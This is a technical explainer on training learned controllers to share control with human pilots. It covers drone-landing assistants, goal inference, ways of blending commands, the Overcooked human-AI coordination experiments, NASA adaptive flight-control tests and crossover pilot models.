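# Training learned controllers to share control with human pilots, using pilot models and mutual adaptation

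## Shared control and the terms needed to follow it

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller both influence a machine's commands during the same task. For example, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, asked 28 people to land a small physical drone on one of nine platforms, each half a metre square, while standing 11 metres away. From that distance it is hard to tell whether the drone is above a platform or slightly behind it. A learned controller altered the stick commands in half of the landings. It could only infer which platform people were aiming for from how they flew. People landed successfully 51.4% of the time on their own and 98.2% of the time with the controller.

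The pilot is the person at the controls, and the assistant is the learned controller (called a "copilot" in some papers). "Pilot" can also mean a program that issues commands as a person might. These simulated pilots matter because an assistant needs more practice than volunteers can give; one discussed below needed 100 million time steps.

### One control cycle

Two downward-facing depth cameras on the drone send images to a base station, where a neural network compresses them into a short list of numbers describing the ground below and where it is safe to land. Motion-capture cameras around the room track the drone's position. The pilot watches the drone, estimates where it is relative to the chosen platform, and moves the sticks to set a target velocity in three dimensions. The assistant receives the image summary, the drone's position and velocity, the pilot's command, and a record of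 the previous step that includes its own last output. It then produces its own target velocity. Software averages the two velocities and sends the result to the onboard flight controller, which drives the motors to follow it. The pilot sees the drone move, and the cycle repeats. In the simulator that Backman and colleagues used for training, each cycle lasted 200 milliseconds.

Suppose the pilot commands 0.6 metres per second to the right and the assistant 0.2 to the left, and the drone drifts right at 0.2. The pilot expected three times that speed, and may push harder, ease off, or conclude that the drone is further away than it looked. Each reaction changes the pilot's next command, and therefore the assistant's next input. People steer by watching what their own commands do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an assistant that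 consistently ignores a pilot's input can make that input worse, because the pilot loses the feedback needed to improve it. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) notes that help may arrive at the wrong moment or with too much force if it is based on a wrong model of the person.

In early work on undersea robots, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where human and computer are active at the same time, from trading control, where they take turns. Conventional autopilots trade control. They fly until conditions exceed their capabilities and then hand over to the pilot. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) describes these handovers as late and bumpy, which is one reason to look for alternatives. That paper uses "shared control" loosely enough to include trading. *A Topology of Shared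 Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) uses a stricter definition, in which person and robot act together in one cycle of perception and action, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes warning lights and decision aids, which support only perception. It therefore also excludes collision advice in a cockpit, although the designers of such advice face much the same uncertainty about what the pilot will do in response.

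Many papers use the term "shared autonomy" instead of "shared control", and *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as interchangeable. It reviews 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 in three general robotics venues, and classes 32 of them as blending the human's input with the controller's and 20 as using reinforcement learning. Only 11 concern drones, so much of what follows about flight relies on work with robot arms and games.

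### States, actions, policies and values

The drone assistant learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores, and shifts towards actions that lead to higher scores. The standard mathematical model for this kind of learning problem is the Markov decision process.

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the drone's position and speed and the layout of the platforms. An action is what the assistant outputs at one step, here a target velocity. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. Pilots have policies too, though nobody has written them down. The reward is the score at each step. Backman and colleagues rewarded the assistant for setting all four legs on a platform and penalized it for landing far from the intended platform, moving fast near the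 ground, and disagreeing with the pilot.

What the assistant learns to maximise is the discounted sum of rewards over the whole flight, known as the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The drone assistant used 0.99, so at five cycles per second, a reward five seconds away keeps about 78% of its weight.

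The value of an action, usually written Q, is the return to expect after taking that action in a given state and following a given policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

A sharp sideways correction might reduce the immediate reward because it departs from the pilot's command, but still have a high value because it puts the drone over the platform.

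In shared control, this expectation also covers what the pilot does next. A correction may have a high value with a pilot who accepts it and a low value with one who resists it. An assistant's values therefore always depend on a particular pilot or an assumption about pilots. A controller that has only flown alone has learned the values for flying without pilot input.

### The goal that only the pilot knows

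The reward in the drone task depends on which platform the pilot has in mind, and no sensor measures that. The assistant therefore observes only part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) formulates shared autonomy this way, and *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest version. The state is a pair (x, g), where x is the visible situation and g is the pilot's goal. The assistant receives x and the pilot's command u, but never g.

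The commands are evidence about g, because a pilot heading for the left platform pushes left more often than one heading for the right. Given a model of the pilot, π_h(u | x, g), Bayes' rule converts a run of commands into a probability for each goal:

$$p(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_t) \;\propto\; p(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi_h(u_k \mid x_k, g)$$

Suppose a drone pilot is equally likely to want either of two platforms. In the pilot model, people push left 80% of the time when they want the left platform and 30% of the time, through misjudgement, when they want the right one. After one leftward push, the probability that the pilot wants the left platform rises from 50% to 73%, and after a second it reaches 88%. If real pilots misjudge more often than the model allows, these probabilities are too high, and the assistant can start steering the drone towards the wrong platform.

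Javdani and colleagues found that a system that waits until one goal is nearly certain before helping gives no help for most of the task. In an experiment where people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food, such a system took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping and helped only 31% of the time. Their alternative computes the expected cost of each possible action under every goal, averages those costs using the goals' current probabilities, and takes the action with the lowest average. If several bites lie ahead, it can move forward before it is clear which one the person wants. The calculation assumes that the goal will become known at the next step, so the system never acts just to learn the goal. The researchers think this is acceptable because the person continually supplies new evidence.

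If the assistant moves the arm left and the software counts that motion as a sign of what the person wants, the system becomes more confident in its own guess without any new input from the person. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the probabilities from the person's commands only.

Reddy and colleagues drop the explicit probabilities. Their assistant receives the pilot's command as an input alongside position and speed, and a neural network learns in training how commands relate to success. This method needs no list of goals or explicit model of the pilot, which makes it attractive for open-ended tasks. However, Bayesian inference worked better in their simulations when a decent pilot model was available. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same hidden-goal formulation for a robot arm and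 also leaves the goal implicit in the commands.

Backman and colleagues trained a version of the drone assistant that received the true platform as an input. Its landing error at the end of training was 57% below that of comparable versions that had to infer the platform, and it did not land on wrong platforms. The gap was much smaller in a later simulated test on the nine-platform layout, where the error was 4.2 centimetres for the version given the platform and 5.3 centimetres for the version that inferred it. Without help, the simulated pilot missed by 36 centimetres. With platforms 1.4 metres apart, the assistant seems to get most of the information it needs from the stick commands.

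### Combining the two commands

Once both commands exist, something has to turn them into one. Three methods recur in this literature.

- Averaging sends the vehicle the midpoint of the two commands, or some other weighted mixture of them.
- Executing the acceptable action closest to the pilot's means discarding every action whose value falls too far below the best one and then carrying out the remaining action most similar to what the pilot asked for, with a setting called the tolerance fixing how far is too far.
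- Adding a small correction keeps the pilot's command and adds a learned adjustment to it, which training keeps as small as the task permits.

Averaging is the simplest method and is still used. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's commands with the output of a large pretrained robot model. The known weakness of averaging is that two good commands can have a bad average. If the pilot's command steers left around a tree and the controller's steers right, their average steers into the tree. Javdani and colleagues raise this objection against systems that choose the two commands independently. The objection is weaker against the drone assistant, which receives the pilot's command before producing its own and learned from the results of the averaged motion.

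The closest-acceptable-action rule comes from Reddy and colleagues, who used it with small sets of actions, six in a lunar-landing video game and eighteen on a real quadrotor. It is harder to apply when commands vary continuously. Schaff and Walter (2020) developed the correction method for that case in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*. The vehicle executes a = a_h + a_r, the human action plus a residual, and the assistant is trained to find the smallest residual that still meets requirements any pilot would share, such as not crashing. If the residual were not kept small, the assistant could avoid collisions by cancelling every command and keeping the vehicle still. The requirements do not depend on the destination, so the assistant does not need to infer it.

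All three methods mix the pilot's and machine's inputs in software, so the pilot cannot feel the machine's input through the stick. Abbink and colleagues distinguish this input mixing from haptic shared control, where person and machine both apply force to the same stick or wheel. They argue that a pilot should perceive directly how the machine is shaping a command, without waiting for the vehicle to respond. Pilots in the drone experiment, however, could tell what the assistant was doing only by watching the drone, whose distance they could barely judge.

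### Training partners, and three different problems

An assistant trained alone learns with no human or human model affecting the controls. Reddy and colleagues began this way to save their volunteers' time, then continued training with data from each real pilot. In self-play, which is common in games, an agent trains with copies of itself as partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) reports that self-play tends to produce agents fitted too closely to their training partners.

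Behaviour cloning fits a model to recordings of people so that it imitates what they do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing a cooperative cooking game and fitted a network that takes in the state of the kitchen and outputs a probability for each of six possible moves. They fitted a second network, called a held-out model, to separate recordings and kept it out of training so that they could test their agents with a partner the agents had not met. Cloning copies people's mistakes as well as their skill, which *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) counts as a defect in an agent that has to perform well. Copied mistakes are useful in a simulated pilot, though, and Schaff and Walter wanted their cloned novices to make human-like errors because the assistant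 has to correct such errors.

A best response is the policy that scores highest when paired with a given partner policy. It may score poorly with other partners. Carroll and colleagues approximated a best response by treating the cloned player as part of the game environment and running ordinary reinforcement learning. The definition can also be extended to a group of partners, where the best response is the policy with the highest average score across the group. Strouse looked for such a policy using a population of self-play agents.

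"Modelling the pilot" can mean three different problems. The easiest is predicting a fixed pilot, whose policy is unknown but stays the same from one flight to the next, with or without assistance. This problem can in principle be solved from recordings. Sha and colleagues used less than five minutes of them, assuming that people's commands follow a consistent pattern whether or not the assistant is on. Javdani and colleagues also assume that the person doesn't take the assistance into account.

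Coping with different pilots is harder, even if each is consistent. A full push on the stick may signal urgency from a cautious pilot but nothing in particular from a bold one, and the assistant isn't told which kind of pilot is flying. The pilot's habits are therefore a second hidden quantity, alongside the goal.

The remaining problem is that a pilot's behaviour can change in response to the assistant. Reddy and colleagues saw this in their quadrotor test, in which people had to land on a pad with the camera pointing at a chosen object. On their own, the pilots gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With the assistant running, they turned the camera towards the object first and then largely left the assistant to fly to the pad. The test had only four pilots, so the result is close to anecdotal, but it shows why recordings of unassisted flight can mislead, since they don't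 contain the behaviour that the assistant has to predict. Javdani and colleagues deliberately left this case out. They point instead to a model by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues that estimates, during the task, each person's adaptability, which is how likely that person is to change goals in response to the robot. They describe that model as more general than their own, but computationally intractable when states and actions are continuous, as they are in flight.

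## How a controller trained alone fails with a person

Learning programs that practised only with other programs have played Go and Dota well against human experts. Carroll and colleagues argue that this success depended on the games being competitive, and that the same training can't be expected to prepare an assistant to work with a human partner, such as a pilot.

### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

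Carroll and colleagues illustrate the point with two small decision trees. In each, the agent goes left or right and the human then chooses a reply. In the competitive tree, the agent assumes the human will choose the reply that hurts it most, so it goes right, where it expects to score 3. If the human mistakenly chooses the other reply, the agent scores 7. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same score, and the agent assumes the human will choose the best reply, so it goes left, expecting 8. The human chooses the wrong reply and both score 1, the worst possible outcome.

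The difference comes from what the agent's expectation represents. If u(a, h) is the agent's score when it does a and the human replies with h, the agent plans for

$$\max_a \min_h u(a,h) \;\;\text{(competitive)} \qquad\qquad \max_a \max_h u(a,h) \;\;\text{(cooperative)}$$

The competitive score is calculated for the opponent's reply that is worst for the agent, so if the opponent makes a mistake, the agent scores the same or better. A partner's mistake can only leave the agent's score the same or lower it, because the cooperative score is calculated for the partner's best reply.

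An agent given its partner's error rate could allow for mistakes. If the partner chooses the wrong reply 40% of the time, going left yields 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 on average, so a branch that reliably yields 6 would be better. The agent in the example plans correctly but uses the wrong model of the person.

A "mistake" here is any response the agent did not expect, even a sensible one. Agents that train together can settle on private conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, some agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which a human would not guess. Similarly, two copies of an assistant trained together might learn to always pass obstacles on the left. The assistant would then work against a pilot who goes right, even though going right is not an error.

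Mixed teams of people and programs have done well at Dota and at a capture-the-flag game, which is some evidence that a controller trained alone can work with a person. Carroll and colleagues suggest the programs may simply have been strong individual players, in games where individual skill matters more than coordination. Training alone can also be enough for some assistants, as a later section shows.

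### The Overcooked experiment

To measure the effect, Carroll and colleagues built their cooking game, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens make coordination difficult in different ways:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
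- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to different equipment, so they do best by dividing the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks have to avoid meeting head-on.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter, which is less obvious than carrying them round it.

After discarding incomplete and very poor games, the researchers had about 16 recordings of human pairs per kitchen (range 12 to 17). They split these at random between the clone used in training and the held-out model. They trained several versions and chose one of each by hand so that the held-out model was slightly the better player, as they expected a real person to be. Both clones often got stuck, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in the same position.

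The researchers trained three kinds of agent with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The first trained by self-play. The second used population-based training, in which a group of agents practise in pairs and altered copies of the best regularly replace the worst. The third began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the training clone. For comparison, the researchers also had the training clone play as the agent.

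The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with partners like themselves but far worse with the held-out model, where they struggled even to match the clone. The agent trained against the clone did better than both.

Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a slow or clumsy partner limits what any team can score. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly against the held-out model and called its score the "gold standard". It was lower than the self-play agents' score with themselves, because the partner was human-like, but well above their score with the held-out model. The rest of the drop came from the self-play agents' inability to work with this partner.

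The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). Overall, people scored higher with the agent trained against the clone than with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population-trained one (p < 0.01). It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some cases it also did significantly better than pairs of people.

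The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. The held-out model could not learn, so the agents' habits kept hurting performance just as much. A test with a fixed pilot model can therefore exaggerate the harm done by training alone, although here people did the adapting that the agent could not.

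Carroll and colleagues blame the trained agent's weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit on the clones, which were poor models of people there.

A wrong model of the partner did more damage to a planner. In the two kitchens where the computation was feasible, the researchers tested a program that works out the best joint plan for both cooks, takes its own first step, and then plans again. It scored even higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with theirs, but its score collapsed with the held-out model, largely because it planned for a partner who never wasted a step. A planner given the held-out model itself did well, but one that relied on the training clone got stuck in loops and could do much worse. The loops may have persisted because the researchers had made the clones deterministic for this test. Both clones came from recordings of the same game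 in the same kitchen, so even a fairly small error about the partner can ruin a plan that depends on predicting the partner's moves.

Clones might be better training partners because they behave more randomly than self-play agents, which exposes an agent to more situations, rather than because they resemble humans. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because population-based training should also have made agents more robust but did not solve the problem. That evidence is fairly weak, since the agents in the population all had the same network design and learned from one another. The planner's result is better evidence, because the planner can plan from any situation and still did badly. Carroll and colleagues accept that sufficiently varied training might recover most of the loss, and later researchers explored this possibility with populations of partners.

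One conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues also noted that the error bars in the submitted version overlapped in all but two kitchens. Another asked whether playing the kitchens in a fixed order had allowed learning in one to affect the next. The overall advantage of training with a human model looks real, but the results for individual kitchens are much less certain.

### What NASA's test pilots experienced

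Related evidence comes from flight tests of adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings in the air to compensate for damage or failures. Engineers tuned these controllers in simulators with pilots at the controls, and the controllers continued to adapt while a pilot flew, so they were not trained alone. However, they adapted to reduce tracking error, the difference between how the aircraft moved and how it should have responded to the stick according to a reference model. Tracking error does not measure how hard the pilot is working or what the pilot will do next.

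In 2006 NASA tested a neural network of this kind on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With that surface stuck, moving the stick forward or back produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and used the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), to rate how easy it was to hold position precisely. Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2.

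| Frozen position of the stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal setting | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees away, Pilot A said the aircraft felt much like the undamaged one, but Pilot B ran into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it rocking from side to side. Bomben, Smolka and other pilots and engineers on the project report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that, with the same failure, Pilot B also tried to keep a gunsight on a turning aircraft. Switching the network on worsened the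 ratings for precise tracking from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. In another test, Pilot B felt no tendency to oscillate when using gentler stick movements.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation to one network weight that fed roll signals into the pitch controls. Another weight could have offset this effect, but it hardly changed. To keep the network from constantly reacting to small errors, the engineers had set it to ignore errors smaller than 120% of those seen in moderately aggressive simulated flying. The roll errors stayed below this threshold even while the pilot was struggling with the oscillation, so the learning rule treated them as zero.

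A separate fault explains why the engineers needed such large thresholds. Burken, Hanson and colleagues found in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that one of the network's inputs was closely tied to the error it was learning from, so the weight on that input tended to keep growing. Signals also took 50 to 63 milliseconds to pass between the network and the flight computer. When the pilot moved the stick, this delay produced a tracking error, and the network increased the weight in response. The larger weight made the controls more sensitive and could eventually cause an oscillation, which produced more error and increased the weight even faster. The oscillation could continue after the pilot stopped moving the stick. The redesigned network no longer used that input, and in later flights with control-surface failures it performed significantly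 better than both the old network and the aircraft without adaptation. The trouble on the NF-15B therefore came largely from a particular design, and adaptation can work with a pilot in the loop.

The pilots were adapting too. When Pilot A first flew with the frozen stabilator, without help from the network, the pilot complained of a "real huge PIO tendency" (pilot-induced oscillation). On a later flight, Pilot A rated the same failure two points better for holding position and three points better for getting into position. Pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. The ratings are therefore hard to interpret, because practice alone helped Pilot A at least as much as the network did in any of the formation tests. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not already flown with the milder failures.

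NASA later tested three simpler adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues required that the controllers not make an undamaged aircraft noticeably harder to fly. The most complex one failed. The only pilot to try all three rated it 5 for bringing the sights onto another aircraft, and "had to back out of the loop a little bit" to let the motion die down. Its tracking error was only slightly worse than the ordinary controller's. One of its adaptive settings was changing the pilot's pitch commands, so the same stick movement did not always have the same effect.

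A severe roll oscillation occurred with another version during formation flight, while the software was simulating a loss of roll damping, the natural resistance to rolling. Turbulent air from the leading aircraft's wingtip pushed the test aircraft steadily to one side. The controller had already found the setting that cancelled the failure, but the steady push drove that setting to zero and then equally far in the wrong direction, which roughly doubled the failure's effect. The pilot repeated the task, and the published rating comes from the second attempt.

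The same flights also produced some of the best evidence in favour of adaptive control. All three controllers made it easier to get into position after a loss of pitch or roll damping. In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues also tested a failure that mixed roll commands into pitch. For precise tracking, all three pilots rated the most complex controller as highly as the undamaged aircraft. However, tracking error is a poor substitute for pilots' ratings. When the stabilator was frozen, the most complex controller greatly reduced tracking error without improving the ratings. In other cases, the simpler controllers earned better ratings while their tracking error stayed the same or got worse.

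More than a decade later, Habboush and Yildiz (2022) wrote in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* that adaptive controllers were still uncommon in piloted aircraft because of these unfavourable interactions. They proposed testing controllers against a simulated pilot that also adapts and has a human reaction delay.

### Finding out what went wrong

The comparisons that Carroll and colleagues made can serve as a diagnostic procedure for other assistants. It needs four scores on the same task:

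1. The controller's score with itself. In flight, this means flying alone or with a copy of the controller supplying the pilot's commands.
2. Its score with a held-out pilot model.
3. The score of a second controller, trained directly against that held-out model and tested with it.
4. The original controller's score with people.

Suppose a controller scores 200 with itself and 80 with the held-out pilot model, while a controller trained for that model scores 150 with it. The 50-point drop from 200 to 150 is roughly the effect of an imperfect pilot, and the 70-point drop from 150 to 80 is the effect of training with the wrong partner. Better training of the assistant could recover only the 70 points.

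If the original controller then scores 120 with people, the pilot model predicted too low a score, perhaps because people learned how the controller behaves. If it scores 50, real pilots do something harmful that the model leaves out. Either result is a reason to improve the pilot model before training with it again.

A controller's score when paired with itself can be misleadingly low, because reinforcement learning can fail to master one side of a task. In one simulated version of Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with a human model outscored a pair of agents, which Carroll and colleagues take as a sign that the human's role was hard to learn. If a controller scores only slightly worse with a person than with itself, or scores better, it may just be playing the pilot's role poorly when paired with itself.

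An easier check needs only recordings of people using the controller. Self-play trains an agent to work with a partner that acts as it would, so the researchers measured how well each agent's policy predicted what people did. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted people badly, while the clones did reasonably well. A controller that fails this check is likely to have trouble with real partners.

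Scores and predictions can still miss what the NASA pilots noticed. Several kinds of behaviour are visible to an observer or in the recorded commands:

- The controller waits for something that never happens. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot. They stood waiting for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was busy filling the bottom one.
- The same conflict keeps recurring. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.
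- The pair repeats a sequence of actions without making progress, as the planner did with the wrong human model.
- The vehicle oscillates while the pilot's commands and its motion are out of step. Oscillation that continues after the pilot lets go points to the controller.
- The pilot flies more gently than the task requires, or holds a constant correction.

The last of these is easy to overlook, because a skilled pilot can keep a decent score by working harder. Schaefer and colleagues measured it by plotting the pilot's forward-and-back stick movements against the sideways ones. When roll commands also affected pitch, the points fell along a sloping line, and the slope showed how much the pilot was compensating. The most complex controller nearly halved that slope, and pilots reported less work.

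## Choosing a model of the pilot

Testing a controller with a held-out pilot requires a model of the pilot, as does most training. The model must predict what a person will do next, given what the vehicle and the assistant have just done. Engineers have written equations for how people track a target, added rules that change those equations when the aircraft changes, and trained networks on recorded flying or on judgements about it. These models need very different amounts of data and fail in different situations.

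### The crossover model

The oldest models describe a task in which the pilot sees only an error, such as the gap between the desired and actual pitch angle, and moves the stick to reduce it. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, use a common form:

$$Y_h(s) = K\,\frac{T_L s + 1}{T_I s + 1}\,e^{-\tau s}$$

In this notation, multiplying by s means taking a rate of change, and dividing by s means accumulating over time. K is how hard the pilot pushes for a given error. T_L is how much the pilot anticipates by reacting to the error's rate of change, T_I is how much the pilot smooths the response, and τ is the delay before the command takes effect.

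Pilots choose these settings to suit the aircraft. Suppose the stick sets the rate of pitch, so that the pitch angle is the accumulated stick movement, A/s. Pushing in proportion to the error is then enough, and pilot and aircraft together give KA e^(−τs)/s. If the aircraft is also slow to reach the commanded rate, its response is A/(s(s + a)). The pilot can cancel the extra lag by anticipating with T_L = 1/a, which leaves (KA/a) e^(−τs)/s. If the angle follows the stick directly, the pilot smooths instead, and heavy smoothing behaves much like accumulation. The product has the same form each time:

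$$Y_h(s)\,Y_p(s) \approx \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-\tau s}}{s}$$

The crossover model, which Duane McRuer and colleagues developed from experiments in the 1960s, treats pilot and aircraft together as an integrator with a delay. The crossover frequency ω_c is roughly how fast the pair can correct errors. The pair responds strongly to errors that vary more slowly than ω_c and weakly to faster ones. The approximation holds only near ω_c, but that region matters most for stability.

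*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2020) fits curves to older measurements of ω_c. For a target whose fastest component moves at 1.5 radians per second (rad/s), the curves give an ω_c of about 5.1 rad/s when the aircraft follows the stick directly, 4.5 when the stick sets a rate, and 3.2 when it sets an acceleration.

Take a crossover of 3 rad/s, at which one full cycle lasts about 2.1 seconds. A correction that arrives half a cycle late, or 180 degrees, pushes the aircraft further from the target. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can take at crossover before that happens. The integrator uses up 90 degrees and the delay uses ω_cτ radians:

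$$\text{phase margin} = 180^\circ - 90^\circ - 57.3^\circ \times \omega_c\tau$$

With a total delay of 0.2 seconds, ω_cτ is 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, which leaves 56.

| Total delay | Phase margin at 3 rad/s | Crossover that would keep a 56-degree margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 56° | 3 rad/s |
| 0.3 s | 38° | 2 rad/s |
| 0.4 s | 21° | 1.5 rad/s |
| 0.52 s | almost 0° | 1.15 rad/s |

### What the calculation says about assistants

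An assistant that adds lag reduces this margin. If it updates the vehicle's command every 200 milliseconds and holds it in between, the pilot's input arrives 100 milliseconds late on average, even with instant computation. That delay adds 17 degrees of phase lag at 3 rad/s.

Amplifying the pilot's commands also brings the loop closer to instability. The loop becomes unstable when its overall gain reaches 2.6 times its original value with a delay of 0.2 seconds, or 1.31 times with a delay of 0.4 seconds.

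Pilots can recover the margin by flying more gently. To keep a 56-degree margin with a 0.4-second delay, they have to halve the crossover frequency, which means correcting errors half as fast. The NASA pilot who eased off to let the aircraft's motion die down was probably making this kind of trade. A controller trained without a pilot isn't penalized for such lag, because no pilot's corrections pass through the controller.

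An intermittent lag is likely to be worse than a constant one. If the assistant adds 0.2 seconds of lag only when it intervenes, a pilot used to 0.2 seconds in total will at first keep flying at the old crossover frequency, with a phase margin of 21 degrees instead of 56.

The delay can also grow with the size of the commands, because control surfaces have a maximum speed. Andrievsky and colleagues describe this rate limit as the main factor behind pilot-induced oscillations. They studied a model of the X-15 research aircraft with a simulated pilot whose delay was 0.2 seconds. With rate limits, the control loop can settle after a small disturbance but oscillate indefinitely after a large one. A simulation that always starts near steady flight can miss this oscillation, so tests of an assistant should include large upsets and abrupt stick movements.

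The crossover model needs hardly any data, which makes it a good early check on an assistant's lag and gain. It applies to a trained pilot controlling one variable in steady conditions. Engineers sometimes add a random signal, called the remnant, to represent pilot behaviour that the equation doesn't capture. When the pilot controls several variables at once, they can use an optimal control model, which assumes that a well-trained pilot flies as well as human limits allow. None of these models covers what the pilot wants to do or whether the pilot will comply with collision advice.

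### Models that adapt when the aircraft changes

A fault in a joystick experiment by Eraslan and colleagues shows why a pilot model with fixed settings is not enough. The healthy aircraft responded as 1/(s(s + 10)). The fault added a 0.2-second delay and another lag, giving e^(−0.2s)/(s(s + 5)(s + 10)). Suppose the pilot also has a 0.2-second delay, anticipates enough for the healthy aircraft, and has a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s. At that frequency, the fault weakens the aircraft's response almost sixfold. If the pilot only raises their gain to restore the crossover, the fault's 65 degrees of added phase lag exceed the 56-degree phase margin and the loop becomes unstable. To keep it stable, the pilot has to anticipate more, accept slower tracking, or both.

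Ronald Hess modelled such adjustments with rules based on expert knowledge. Tohidi and Yildiz derived theirs mathematically, by assuming that after a change the pilot works to restore crossover behaviour. Their model repeats the following steps:

1. It calculates how an ideal crossover pair would respond to the target. This is the reference.
2. It estimates where the aircraft will be one reaction delay from now, using the present state and the commands already sent but not yet felt.
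3. It issues a command, which is a weighted sum of the present state x, the commands u from the last τ seconds, and the target r. The weights are the pilot's gains:

$$u(t) = \theta_x x(t) + \int_{-\tau}^{0}\lambda(\eta)\,u(t+\eta)\,d\eta + K_r r(t)$$

4. It subtracts the reference from the actual motion to get an error e.
5. It changes each gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the signal which that gain acted on one delay earlier. For the gains on the state, written θ₁ = θ_x/K_r, the rule is

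$$\dot\theta_1^{\,T}(t) = -\,x(t-\tau)\,e(t)^{T}PB_m$$

P and B_m are fixed matrices that turn the error into a single number, which shows whether the command was too large or too small. If the aircraft suddenly becomes more responsive and overshoots, the model gives a smaller command the next time the aircraft is in a similar state. Tohidi and Yildiz prove that the error shrinks to zero if the delay is below a certain limit. The proof assumes that the delay is constant and the dynamics of the pilot's arm are known.

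The model was tested against eleven students, who used a joystick to make a simulated vehicle follow a moving target on a laptop. The target's motion combined seven sine waves with frequencies up to 1.5 rad/s. After 70 seconds the vehicle's dynamics changed, suddenly in some runs and gradually in others. In one case they went from 4/(s + 1) to 6/(s + 0.5), which raised the vehicle's gain by half and halved its natural response rate. The vehicle's path under the model almost always lay between the highest and lowest of the students' paths. In all six conditions, the average difference between the model and the students was not statistically different from zero.

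That is weak evidence for the adaptation rule. The researchers averaged signed differences over time, so positive and negative differences cancelled. The target swings evenly around zero, so a simulated pilot that never touched the stick could score well on this measure. The comparison of paths is more informative, but with eleven people the band between the highest and lowest is wide. The reference is also quite oscillatory, because the crossover of 4.5 rad/s and delay of 0.3 seconds in the case above leave a phase margin of only 13 degrees. A better test would compare the size of the errors at each moment and include a pilot model with fixed gains to see how much the adaptation adds.

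The 2020 model assumes that the aircraft's own controller does not adapt. Habboush and Yildiz removed this assumption in 2022, which brings the model closer to the problem of a pilot flying with a learned assistant. Their inner loop is an adaptive controller, and their outer loop is the pilot. The pilot knows the normal aircraft but not the fault, and to the pilot, the aircraft seems to keep changing as the controller adapts. The pilot model again predicts one delay ahead and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference from crossover behaviour. When the desired command exceeds the stick's limits, the model estimates how much of the error comes from the limits and leaves that part out of the adjustment, so that the simulated pilot does not keep changing its gains to correct an error that no gain could fix.

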